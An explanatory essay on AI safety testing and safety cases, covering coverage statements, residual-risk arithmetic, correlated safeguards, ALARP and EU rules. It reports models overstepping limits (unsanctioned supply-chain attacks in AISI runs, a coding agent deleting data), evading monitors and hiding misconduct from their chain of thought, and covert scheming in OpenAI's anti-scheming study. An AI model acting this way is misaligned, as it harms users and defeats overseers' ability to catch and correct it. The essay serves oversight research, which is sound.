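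AISI was careful not to overstate the models' abilities. Its network had automated protection but no human defenders, one important Windows security feature was off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. A deputy chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, who might need far less than 42.6 hours.

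### Memorised answers, broad names and large totals

Training on the tested cases can make a result look more general than it is. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. But the flaws were public, and in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one from the same software and used that. So OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still did much better than Sol and found two previously unknown flaws, so memory was not the main reason for its lead.

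Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is in a capability test, which errs on the side of caution, but it makes the model look safer in a test of behaviour. Building new cases after training, as OpenAI did for Auto-review, guards against exact repetition, but protects less well against a model that has learned to behave in one recognisable type of situation.

A suite's name can also overstate what its tests cover. The heading "Obeying Restrictions" in the Astra card covers three tests, but readers who see only the heading and a good score will think the result applies to restrictions in general. "Alignment" is broader still. The LessWrong review asks OpenAI to be precise: "If you mean 'better on the evals,' say that." It quotes an exchange in which an OpenAI employee who posts as roon agreed that low rates of cheating are not the same as alignment, but maintained that "in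 some real sense Astra is more aligned than Sol". That may be true, but a single word can't convey that the honeypot and office results support this view while the supply-chain results count against it. AISI named its own evaluation after the one behaviour it tests for, unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, so readers are much less likely to misunderstand what it covers.

A large number of tests can also hide gaps in coverage. AISI's main evaluation ran 100 scenarios five times each, but every run looked for one type of misconduct. AISI says it is very unlikely to have discovered every relevant form. Suppose a developer reports 1,000 tests without a failure, of which 960 concern insults and 10 each concern fraud, sabotage, data theft and weapons. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3% for insults but 26% for each of the other four hazards. The total would look just as impressive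 if the developer had not tested for weapons at all. Listing the hazards tested, with the number of independent scenarios for each, would show these gaps.

### Whether other layers make up for the gaps

Developers reply that no suite can be complete. "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", OpenAI writes in its account of the long-running model, so it combines tests with limited release, monitoring and the ability to pause. The point about completeness is plainly right, since a developer that had to test every possible condition before making any claim could never make one.

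The July case also gives some support to the second half. Limited use revealed failures that the tests had missed. OpenAI then paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed.

Monitoring compensates for a missing test only if it leads to action before the damage is done. OpenAI closed the model's GitHub submission after other contestants had seen it, and several used its method in their own entries. That was harmless because the submission contained a useful training technique. If it had contained malicious code, closing it would not have protected anyone who had already run it.

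The layers can also miss the same failures. Suppose tests catch 90 of 100 serious kinds of failure before release, and monitoring catches nine of the remaining ten, so only one gets through. If the same people designed the monitor from the same list of worries, it may catch only three of the ten, and seven get through. OpenAI checked its new monitoring by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had already misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged the misses to be minor, but replaying known failures can't measure how well the monitor finds new ones.

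One layer may also weaken as another improves. Astra did better than Sol on most of OpenAI's behaviour tests, but its chain of thought reveals less about misconduct, and it can sometimes evade monitors when testers ask it to. AISI, quoted by Help Net Security, expects that sandboxing and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

Layered evidence can support a broader claim than tests alone, provided that the later layers have been tested on failures that weren't used to design them. That claim is about the whole system, so it doesn't apply to a customer who runs the model without the monitor.

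### Writing a coverage statement

A developer can prevent most of these misunderstandings with a short statement beside the result. The developer should state what the tests covered along each of the five lines, what they left out, and which omissions would most change the claim. Identifying those omissions takes the most judgement, because the list of untested conditions is endless and a reader can't tell which ones matter.

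A rough calculation helps to rank the untested conditions. If a condition makes up a share *u* of real use and the model might fail there at a rate *r*, it adds about *u* × *r* to the overall failure rate. Suppose the tests support an upper bound of 0.1% for ordinary work, and 2% of use is runs that last for days. If those runs fail 5% of the time, they add 0.1 percentage points, roughly doubling the upper bound. A condition that could have an effect that large belongs in the statement, and so does a rarer one if a single failure would be very serious. Nobody knows *r* in advance, but incidents, results from similar models and other people's tests can suggest a plausible value.

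For Astra's results at launch, updated with AISI's later figures, a statement might read:

In our tests, Astra did not attack either of two planted services while working on very hard hacking problems, and it did not try to get past a refusal by Auto-review in simulated office work. We ran both tests at maximum reasoning effort and without our system-level safeguards. The tests do not cover other kinds of boundary, work that lasts for days, or people who try to talk the model into overstepping. We would have to revise the claim most for agents with internet access and loosely worded limits. In a UK AISI simulation of that situation, with cyber safeguards off, Astra completed attacks on outside software projects in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

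## Building a residual-risk claim in a safety case

A coverage statement gives the conditions a test result applies to, but not how much harm to expect once the model is in use. To estimate that harm, a developer has to combine the result with facts about attackers, safeguards and damage. In a safety case, the developer sets out this reasoning so that other people can look for flaws in it.

### The parts of a safety case

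Every safety case has a top claim about the whole system. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a system is "safe enough" if it does not pose unacceptable risk. No test measures that directly, so the developer breaks the top claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a test or some other record to support.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that could help criminals attack hospital computer networks. Its safety case might contain these parts:

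| Part | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that can be true or false | The model's help will cause fewer than one successful hospital attack a year. |
| Argument | The reasons why the evidence supports the claim | An attack requires that somebody tries, that the safeguards miss it, and that the help makes the difference. |
| Evidence | Data or records | In 1,000 staged attempts, 3 got past the safeguards. |
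| Assumption | Something the developer takes as true without showing it | Real attackers are no more skilled than the testers. |
| Defeater | A specific reason why a claim could be false or its evidence insufficient | The testers had a week for each attempt, and criminals may take months. |

A safety case can easily leave out the argument that connects its evidence to its claim. Feakins and colleagues point to a published framework in which the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning in between. Readers of such a case can check the evidence but can't tell whether it is relevant to the claim.

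Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation, the most common format, the claims are "goals", and the lowest ones point to "solutions", which are references to data or results. In Feakins and colleagues' diagram, the top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The diagram lists two hazardous events below it, deceptive alignment and the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with controls for each during development, at deployment and afterwards. A missing link is easier to spot in a diagram than in prose, but a complete diagram can still contain a false claim.

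The developer also has to decide what counts as the system. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that engineers draw a boundary around the parts they control. If the boundary is too narrow, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if it is too wide, the developer has to answer for things it can't change. In the hospital case, the model and its filters are inside the boundary and the hospitals' own backups are outside. Long adds that engineers usually argue that a system is safe for its intended use in specified conditions, not under deliberate attack. This makes a misuse case harder than most, since the hazard is a person who will change tactics when a safeguard works.

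### What a partial improvement supports

Of the 1,000 staged attempts, 60 got past the safeguards with the previous model and 3 with the new one. Before testing, the developer had decided that a model would pass only if the share of attempts getting past the safeguards was below 0.5% with 95% confidence. The 95% upper bound for 3 in 1,000 is 0.77%, so the new model has not passed.

The evidence supports a claim that fewer than 0.8% of attempts get through, not the safety case's original claim of fewer than 0.5%. The developer can substitute the weaker claim, but must then check whether each claim that depends on it still holds. Otherwise the top claim will rest on the 0.5% figure, which the model never reached.

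The evidence also supports the claim that far fewer attempts get through than before. A developer will most want to publish this claim, but it adds almost nothing to a safety case, because a top claim about risk must specify how much risk remains, which a reduction alone doesn't establish.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that, across a range of tests, covert actions fell after anti-scheming training from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The 0.4% contradicts any claim that o3 does not act covertly, but it supports the claim that o3 did so in fewer than 1 in 100 runs of those tests. OpenAI notes that rare but serious failures remained. The models may also have become better at recognising tests, and in a safety case the developer would have to answer this defeater or record it.

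### A worked misuse case

The developer of the hospital model needs three more inputs to convert the share of attempts that succeed into a level of risk. An attempt here means one person's whole effort, including retries.

expected attacks a year = *N* × *m* × *h*

expected loss a year = *N* × *m* × *h* × *L*

| Input | Low | Best guess | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *N*, serious attempts a year | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 | Banned accounts, police reports |
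| *m*, share that get past the safeguards | 0.08% | 0.3% | 0.77% | 3 of 1,000 staged attempts |
| *h*, chance that one of these leads to an attack that would not otherwise have succeeded | 0.2% | 1% | 5% | Judgement of security experts |
| *L*, loss from one attack | $2 million | $5 million | $20 million | Past attacks |

The best guesses give 0.03 attacks a year, or about one every 33 years, and an expected loss of $150,000 a year. The high values give nearly 1.2 attacks and an expected loss of $23 million a year, and the low values give about one attack every 2,000 years and an expected loss of $1,000 a year.

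The top claim, that there would be fewer than one attack a year, holds comfortably on the best guesses but fails on the high values. If the model had met its pass criterion, the high values would have given 3,000 × 0.5% × 5%, or 0.75 attacks, and the claim would have held. The developer can now weaken the claim to "fewer than 1.2 attacks a year", restrict the model to vetted customers so that there are at most 2,000 attempts, which lowers the high estimate to about 0.8 attacks, or run more tests. If the share stays at 0.3%, about 4,000 staged attempts in total would bring the upper bound below 0.5%.

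The 1.2 is the product of three 95% upper bounds, so it is guaranteed to hold with only 85% confidence, because each bound has a 5% chance of being too low and those chances can add up to 15%. To guarantee 95% overall, each input needs a bound with about 98.3% confidence, which raises the high value of *m* from 0.77% to 0.93% and would raise the other two as well. This method is usually too cautious, since all three inputs are unlikely to be near their limits at once. A simulation that draws each input from a range gives a lower figure, but the developer then has to specify how the inputs vary together. For example, *N* and *m* both rise if news of a successful trick brings in more attackers.

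The expected loss on the high values is about 150 times the loss on the best guesses. Uncertainty about the safeguards contributes a factor of only 2.6 to this gap, while *h* contributes a factor of 5. Even unlimited testing of the safeguards would therefore leave most of the uncertainty. The developer would probably learn more by asking security experts to carry out simulated attacks with and without the kind of help that got through.

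The size of the improvement also depends on the other inputs. The best guess for the old model was 0.6 attacks a year, so the new one seems to cut the risk by 95%, to 0.03. But suppose the new model is also more capable, so that its help is three times as likely to lead to an attack, and twice as many people try to get that help. The risk then falls only to 0.18 attacks a year, a 70% reduction.

### When the miss rates of two safeguards can be multiplied

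The staged attempts in the worked case had to get past two safeguards together, a filter that blocks requests and a monitor that reviews accounts. Suppose instead that the developer had tested them separately, and that the filter missed 5% of attempts and the monitor 6%. It is tempting to multiply these and report that 0.3% get past both. The correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(filter misses) × P(monitor misses, given that the filter missed)

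The second factor is 6% only if an attempt that fools the filter is no more likely than any other to fool the monitor. This is rarely true, since a skilled attacker is good at fooling both. Suppose that one attempt in ten comes from a skilled attacker:

| | Share of attempts | Filter misses | Monitor misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attackers | 90% | 1% | 2% | 0.02% |
| Skilled attackers | 10% | 41% | 42% | 17.2% |
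| All attempts | 100% | 5% | 6% | 1.74% |

Within each group, the two safeguards fail independently. Over all attempts, however, 1.74% get past both, almost six times the 0.3% given by multiplying their average miss rates. In general, the share that gets past both is the product of the two averages plus the covariance of the two miss rates, which measures how much attempts that are hard for one safeguard tend to be hard for the other. Here the covariance is 1.44 percentage points.

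In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each on a million test inputs. Several programs failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

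AI developers rely heavily on layered protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of safeguards, so that if one fails, others help prevent or limit harm. The company relies most on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment. But some causes can defeat several layers at once. A model that has learned to deceive may also keep its intentions out of its chain of thought, so the monitor could be weakest when alignment has failed.

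A developer can avoid the problem by testing the safeguards together, as in the worked case. It can also collect attempts that have already fooled the filter and test the monitor on those. Only about 50 of 1,000 staged attempts fool the filter, and even if the monitor catches all 50, the upper bound on its miss rate for such attempts is 5.8%. With only separate tests and no evidence about dependence, the developer can claim only that the combined miss rate is no higher than the smaller of the two separate rates. That limit is 5% in this example, nearly 17 times the figure from multiplying the two rates.

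### Doubt about the argument

All of these calculations could be correct and the conclusion still wrong, because the argument behind them has a flaw. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability on the condition that the argument is watertight. The theory might be false, the model of the problem might leave something out, or somebody might have made a mistake in the calculation. If *X* is the harm and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

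P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

In the worked case, the best guesses give about a 3% chance of at least one attack in a year. Suppose the developer is 90% sure that its argument is sound and thinks the chance of an attack is 30% if it is flawed. The total chance is then 0.03 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 5.7%. Slightly more than half of that comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

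For very small probabilities, this second term makes up nearly all of the total. Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider as their test case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster there below 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose there is one chance in a million that the argument for this figure is flawed, and in that case one chance in a billion of disaster. The total is then about 10⁻¹⁵, which is 25 orders of magnitude larger than the calculated figure. Both of the new numbers are invented and the total is still tiny, so this is no reason to fear the collider. But once a calculated probability is far below the chance of a mistake, lowering it further adds no safety.

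The formula needs a value for P(*X* | not *A*), and it is hard to know how likely harm is when the reasoning has failed in some unknown way. Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, avoid the guess by assuming the worst. Suppose a developer has confidence 1 − *x* that the probability of failure on each use is below *y*. In the worst case compatible with that belief, the probability is *y* if the developer is right and 1 if it is wrong. The chance that the next use fails is then at most

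(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*

For example, 2,000 clean trials give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.15%. With *x* = 0.05 and *y* = 0.0015, the bound for the next use is about 5.1%, which is 34 times the rate in the claim. Almost all of the bound comes from the 5% doubt, so if the developer reduced *y* to zero but left its confidence at 95%, the bound would still be 5%.

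Whether more testing lowers the 5.1% depends on where the doubt comes from. If the 5% reflects only sampling error, the developer can get a better bound from the same test by choosing a different confidence level. Under a uniform prior, 2,000 clean trials also justify 99.95% confidence that the rate is below 0.38%, which gives a bound of 0.43%. But if the 5% reflects doubt about whether the staged attackers resemble real ones, running more staged attempts will not remove it.

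Experience in real use can lower the bound. The 5.1% includes a 5% chance that the system fails every time, which one use without a failure rules out. After 10 such uses, the worst remaining possibility is a system that fails often enough to matter but not so often that 10 clean uses would be surprising, and the bound falls to 0.33%. After 100 clean uses it is 0.17%, close to the 0.15% in the original claim. This works only if somebody would have noticed a failure and the failure rate stays constant, and neither is safe to assume about a model that might behave well until it gets a better opportunity to misbehave.

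The developer can also lower the bound by limiting the share of uses that could fail if the argument is flawed. If a separate control caps that share at 20%, the bound drops from 5.1% to about 1.1%. The evidence for that control must be independent of the argument, for the same reason as with the filter and the monitor.

### Residual doubts

A single number for confidence hides the reasons behind it, and *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) argues that confidence can't be reduced to one measurement. Assurance 2.0 is their method for building and judging safety cases and similar arguments about security. Reviewers first check whether the argument would hold as a logical proof if its evidence were good, and whether the evidence is strong enough. They also look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument, and record how the developer dealt with each.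 Some defeaters will remain as residual doubts because the world is uncertain. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, but insist that somebody consciously judge each one and write the judgement down.

In the worked case, the residual risk is the chance of hospital attacks that remains with the safeguards on. A residual doubt is uncertainty about the estimate of that risk, such as the possibility that criminals who take longer than the testers' one week will succeed more often. The developer could resolve this doubt by giving some testers three months. If it can't wait that long, it can record the doubt and its likely effect. For example, if the extra time doubles the share of attempts that get through, the high estimate rises from 1.2 attacks a year to 2.3.

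In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox, Krook and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model can't help with cyberattacks. Trying to put numbers on their confidence improved the case, but they found it hard, partly because small doubts add up. If a top-level claim depends on ten supporting claims and the developer is 95% confident in each, the chance that all ten are true is about 60% if they are independent, and could be as low as 50% if they aren't.

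They also propose a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first, and a way to get probabilities for the lowest-level claims from a panel of language models. The models make their estimates separately and then revise them in rounds, as human experts do in the Delphi method. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, which helps a reviewer who wants to know where a 90% came from, but they aren't necessarily correct. Models trained on similar text probably share blind spots, so agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent sources. Most developers will probably find the ranking of defeaters more useful than the panel.

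### Residual risk over the life of the system

Feakins and colleagues argue that a safety case should start when development does. They compare AI to aircraft, which are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They want AI developers to identify the hazards at the start, try to eliminate each one, reduce those they can't eliminate, and document everything done about the remaining risk. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it.

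One example is a model's ability to help with weapons of mass destruction. This ability comes from the training data, which is too large to clean completely, so the developer trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests. Some of these requests still get through, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, in which the model reasons about written safety rules before it answers. The risk owner may then accept that training on human feedback has made the model more inclined to flatter users.

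The example covers order and side effects well, which a test of refusals alone would miss. But it doesn't include an estimate of how many harmful requests still get through after the last step, which is the quantity a risk owner most needs. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative safety-engineering methods to work poorly on systems as unpredictable as frontier AI. That may be true of formal proofs about a model's behaviour, but developers can still count failures and carry the upper bound through the calculation, as in the worked case.

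### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, the day it announced that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases that cover training itself. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

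*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the process. The safety case has to cover alignment training, containment and live monitoring. Once it is finished, another member of the team writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument and assesses the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI must also have a plan to pause all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security hole, could invalidate the case.

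The dissent report is a search for defeaters, and the pause plan allows for the possibility that an accepted argument stops being sound. Both improve on a document that the training team writes and nobody challenges. The weak point is independence, because the dissenter works with the people whose training run is at stake and the reviewers work for a company that wants the model. The guidelines do give auditors enough access to check the contents of the case.

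One of OpenAI's headings is "Residual risk completeness". In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi approves of the list as an aspiration but worries about the pattern of enumerating risks, and doubts that doing everything on the list would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. It is much easier for a developer to show that it has dealt with every risk on a list than to show that the list is complete. The worked case has the same gap, since it counts only hospital attacks.

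In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors to complement its safety cases. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research will assess four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers. One is that "strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion". A single confirmed instance would make this claim false, even if subversion had become much rarer since the previous model. If Apollo finds such instances, OpenAI will need a weaker claim that gives the rate of subversion, and an argument that the rate is low enough. Apollo can publish its conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

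### The case against, and the replies

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer and one of the two researchers behind the 27-program experiment, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People whose job is to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook or explain away contrary evidence. She would rather they try to show that it is unsafe.

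The standard example is the British military's Nimrod aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had done the first two phases of the aircraft's safety case and handed them over in 2004, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team had finished the third in 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers, and that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open. The people involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to document that conclusion.

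A 30-year flying record puts an upper bound on the accident rate, but it is weak evidence about any one rare hazard. A developer can similarly read too much into a large partial improvement. A team that has watched the failure rate fall by 95% can easily assume the remaining failures are acceptable and write the safety case to justify that.

Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" to change what their writers look for. Feakins and colleagues note that Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the idea. They blame bad practice rather than the method, and use the phrase "paper safety" for a case that only rubber-stamps a decision. That reply is fair but incomplete, because good practice depends on people who are free to disagree. A dissent report helps only if it sometimes stops a run, so a developer that wants outsiders to trust its process could publish how often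 dissent reports stop runs.

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) raises the newer objection that we don't yet know, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under great pressure to let development continue, and they would end up approving dangerous models. Westover also points out that a company can do harm without deploying anything, for example if somebody steals its methods. Long, arguing from within safety engineering, reaches the related conclusion that anyone who applies the field's methods to a highly capable AI immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems.

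This objection is much stronger against some claims than others. The developer in the hospital case can stage attempts, count how many get through and check its estimates against real attacks. Nobody can do the same for the claim that a model would not deceive its developers when it mattered, because the model may recognise a staged test. Westover wants risk assessment to be one input among several, with other limits on AI development in place before the science is mature. Developers can accept much of that and still write safety cases, as long as they don't treat an approved case as sufficient permission to continue.

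Critics also doubt the numbers, because a novel risk has no past cases to count. An input such as *h* is therefore a guess, and multiplying guesses can make them look like measurements. In its 2024 sketches of possible safety cases, Anthropic wrote that a case should ideally support a bound on the probability of catastrophe, but it gave no bounds of its own and set no target.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that this problem is neither new nor unique to AI. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either. Probabilities in risk management are often imprecise, contested and based on experts' qualitative judgements. If a choice can't be avoided, and doing nothing is also a choice, we have to work with such probabilities.

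The reply is right that a developer who leaves out the number is still guessing. Calling the risk of hospital attacks "low" also relies on an assumption about *h*, one that readers can't see or dispute. But the estimates in the worked case ran from $1,000 to $23 million a year, so publishing only the best guess of $150,000 would mislead readers. The full range is still useful because it shows that the evidence does not yet support a claim of fewer than one attack a year.

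## Deciding whether the residual risk is acceptable

The hospital model missed its pass criterion, and on the high values its help could lead to 1.2 attacks a year. The test result alone doesn't settle whether the developer should release it, because a model can pass its test and still carry too much risk. If the hospital model had met its 0.5% criterion but 30,000 people a year tried to misuse it instead of 3,000, the high estimate would be 7.5 attacks. A recipe assistant that is rude in 3% of trials would fail a test with a 2% limit, but almost anyone would accept that risk.

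A count of failures is enough to decide whether a model passed, but to decide whether to accept the remaining risk, a developer also needs an estimate of the harm, a risk acceptance criterion (a rule for how much risk to tolerate), and a person with the authority to apply it.

The two decisions fit together best when the developer derives the pass criterion from the acceptance criterion. Suppose the developer will accept fewer than one hospital attack a year. With at most 3,000 attempts and a 5% chance that help leads to an attack, the share *m* that gets past the safeguards must satisfy

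3,000 × *m* × 5% < 1

so *m* must be below 0.67%. A pass criterion of 0.5% therefore leaves a margin of a quarter. The model's upper bound of 0.77% is above both figures, so in this case the missed test is also a reason to doubt that the risk is acceptable. If the developer had chosen 0.5% only because it was a round number, a miss would say very little about the risk.

### After a missed criterion

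The developer can add safeguards and test again. The new test has to cover the whole system, because the earlier counts came from a system without the new safeguards.

It can also restrict access. Limiting the hospital model to vetted customers, with at most 2,000 attempts a year, lowered the high estimate to about 0.8 attacks a year. An approval based on that estimate is valid only while the restriction is effective. If criminals steal enough customer accounts to make 2,600 attempts a year, the high estimate returns to one attack a year.

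A time-limited approval lets the developer release the model for a set period, such as three months, and then decide again. The high estimate for three months is about 0.3 attacks, but if the developer keeps renewing the approval without new evidence, the risk is the same as under a permanent one. Three months may not provide much evidence. The best guess is that there would be about 250 serious attempts in that time. If the developer could recognise all of them and none succeeded, adding them to the 1,000 staged attempts would lower the upper bound from 0.77% to 0.62%. That is just low enough for the acceptance criterion but still misses the pass criterion. A time-limited approval should therefore specify the evidence the developer will collect, and access should end by default if the developer doesn't obtain it.

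Finally, the developer can decide not to release the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Some risk remains even then, because staff may keep using the model and somebody could steal it.

### A fixed limit and "as low as reasonably practicable"

The simplest acceptance criterion is a fixed limit, such as fewer than one attack a year. Outsiders can check whether a developer meets it, and the developer can plan its tests around it. But a developer just under the limit has no reason to reduce the risk further, even if it could remove most of what remains with little work.

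British safety law judges whether a residual risk is acceptable by a rule that engineers call ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever creates a risk has to keep reducing it until they can show that the money, time and trouble needed for the next measure are disproportionate to the risk it would remove. *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a coal mine, established that the disproportion must be gross, so a company may have to spend somewhat more on a measure than the harm it prevents is worth. There is no agreed ratio at which the disproportion becomes gross.

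Britain's safety regulator combines fixed limits with the principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). It treats risks above an upper limit as unacceptable whatever the benefits, and usually asks for nothing further when risks are below a lower limit. Between the limits, people may tolerate a risk in return for benefits, but only if it is ALARP.

Suppose that a coding agent sometimes deletes its users' data by mistake. The old model caused expected losses of $10 million a year and the new one causes $1 million, a tenfold reduction. The developer's upper limit is $2 million, so the new model is within it. Three further measures are available, and the developer considers them in order:

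| Measure | Cost a year | Loss prevented a year | Cost divided by loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user before a large deletion | $100,000 | $800,000 | 0.125 |
| Keep recoverable copies for a month | $150,000 | $100,000 | 1.5 |
| Have a person approve every action | $3 million | $90,000 | 33 |

Despite the tenfold improvement, the risk is not acceptable under ALARP until the developer adds the question before large deletions, because that cheap measure would remove 80% of the remaining risk. The developer should also keep recoverable copies. They cost 1.5 times what they save, but that is probably not gross disproportion. The developer can leave out human approval.

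The improvement does affect whether human approval is worth its $3 million cost. With the old model and no other safeguards, approval would have been well worth it, preventing about $9 million in losses. As a model gets safer, further measures become harder to justify, so the developer should recalculate each one for the new model.

Uncertainty about the risk makes the rule much harder to apply. In the hospital case, the expected loss was $150,000 a year on the best guesses and $23 million on the high values. A second monitor that halved the risk for $500,000 a year would cost nearly seven times the loss it prevents on the best guesses, but less than a twentieth of the loss it prevents on the high values. Under ALARP, the developer has to show that the cost is disproportionate. It can't do that with estimates this far apart, so it should add the monitor or find evidence that narrows the range.

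For a catastrophe, the calculation may require figures that nobody has. If a disaster would cost $200 billion, a measure that lowers its yearly probability by one in 100,000 prevents an expected loss of $2 million a year, but no test can detect a change that small. ALARP is still useful because it requires the developer to list the measures it left out and explain why.

### What the EU rules require

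The EU's AI Act requires both decisions for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's official text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to test these systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Providers must also reduce the risk until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The overall judgement matters because small risks add up. Twenty independent hazards, each with a one in 1,000 chance of causing harm in a year, together have about a 2% chance of causing harm in that year.

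Article 9 also gives an order for reducing risk. Providers start with the design, then add controls for what the design can't eliminate, and then give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system. Providers therefore can't substitute a warning in the manual for a feasible design change.

The article sets no acceptable level of risk and doesn't specify who judges it. It is also unclear how much weight cost may have. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", which sounds stricter than ALARP because it leaves out cost. But the article covers only risks that design, development or technical information may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate, and it refers to an appropriate balance between measures. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the Commission's original approach to acceptability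 unworkable and argued for tests of reasonableness and of costs against benefits. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* links acceptable residual risk to precaution, proportionality and ALARP. That reading is sensible because no provider can list everything that is technically feasible.

Article 9 does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

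General-purpose models such as Astra come under separate rules, which have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's powers to enforce them, including by requesting access to a model or recalling it, began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The strictest duties are for models with "systemic risk", which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says are currently those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can show compliance by following a Code of Practice, which the Commission calls voluntary.

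Under the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a developer writes a framework that describes and justifies its acceptance criteria. The framework must include tiers of risk, the safeguards each tier would require, and an estimate of when the developer's models will reach the next tier. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, quotes the further requirements that the tiers be measurable and that at least one be higher than the model has reached. If the developer finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment from the beginning. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, signatories also commit to using that finding to decide whether to go ahead.

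So the Code doesn't fix an acceptable level of risk either, and a developer could choose a lax one. But the developer has to write down and justify its criteria and notify the EU's AI Office of its framework, so a later change would be visible.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code, adds safety margins that depend on how uncertain the assessment is. For example, a developer with a limit of one hospital attack a year might require an estimate below 0.5 because its staged attackers may not resemble real ones. Restricting the model to vetted customers would then not be enough, because the estimate with that restriction is 0.8.

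### OpenAI's rule and the restricted release of Astra

OpenAI's acceptance criterion, set out in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For a model above a danger threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, can then recommend release, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or different release conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, overseen by a board committee.

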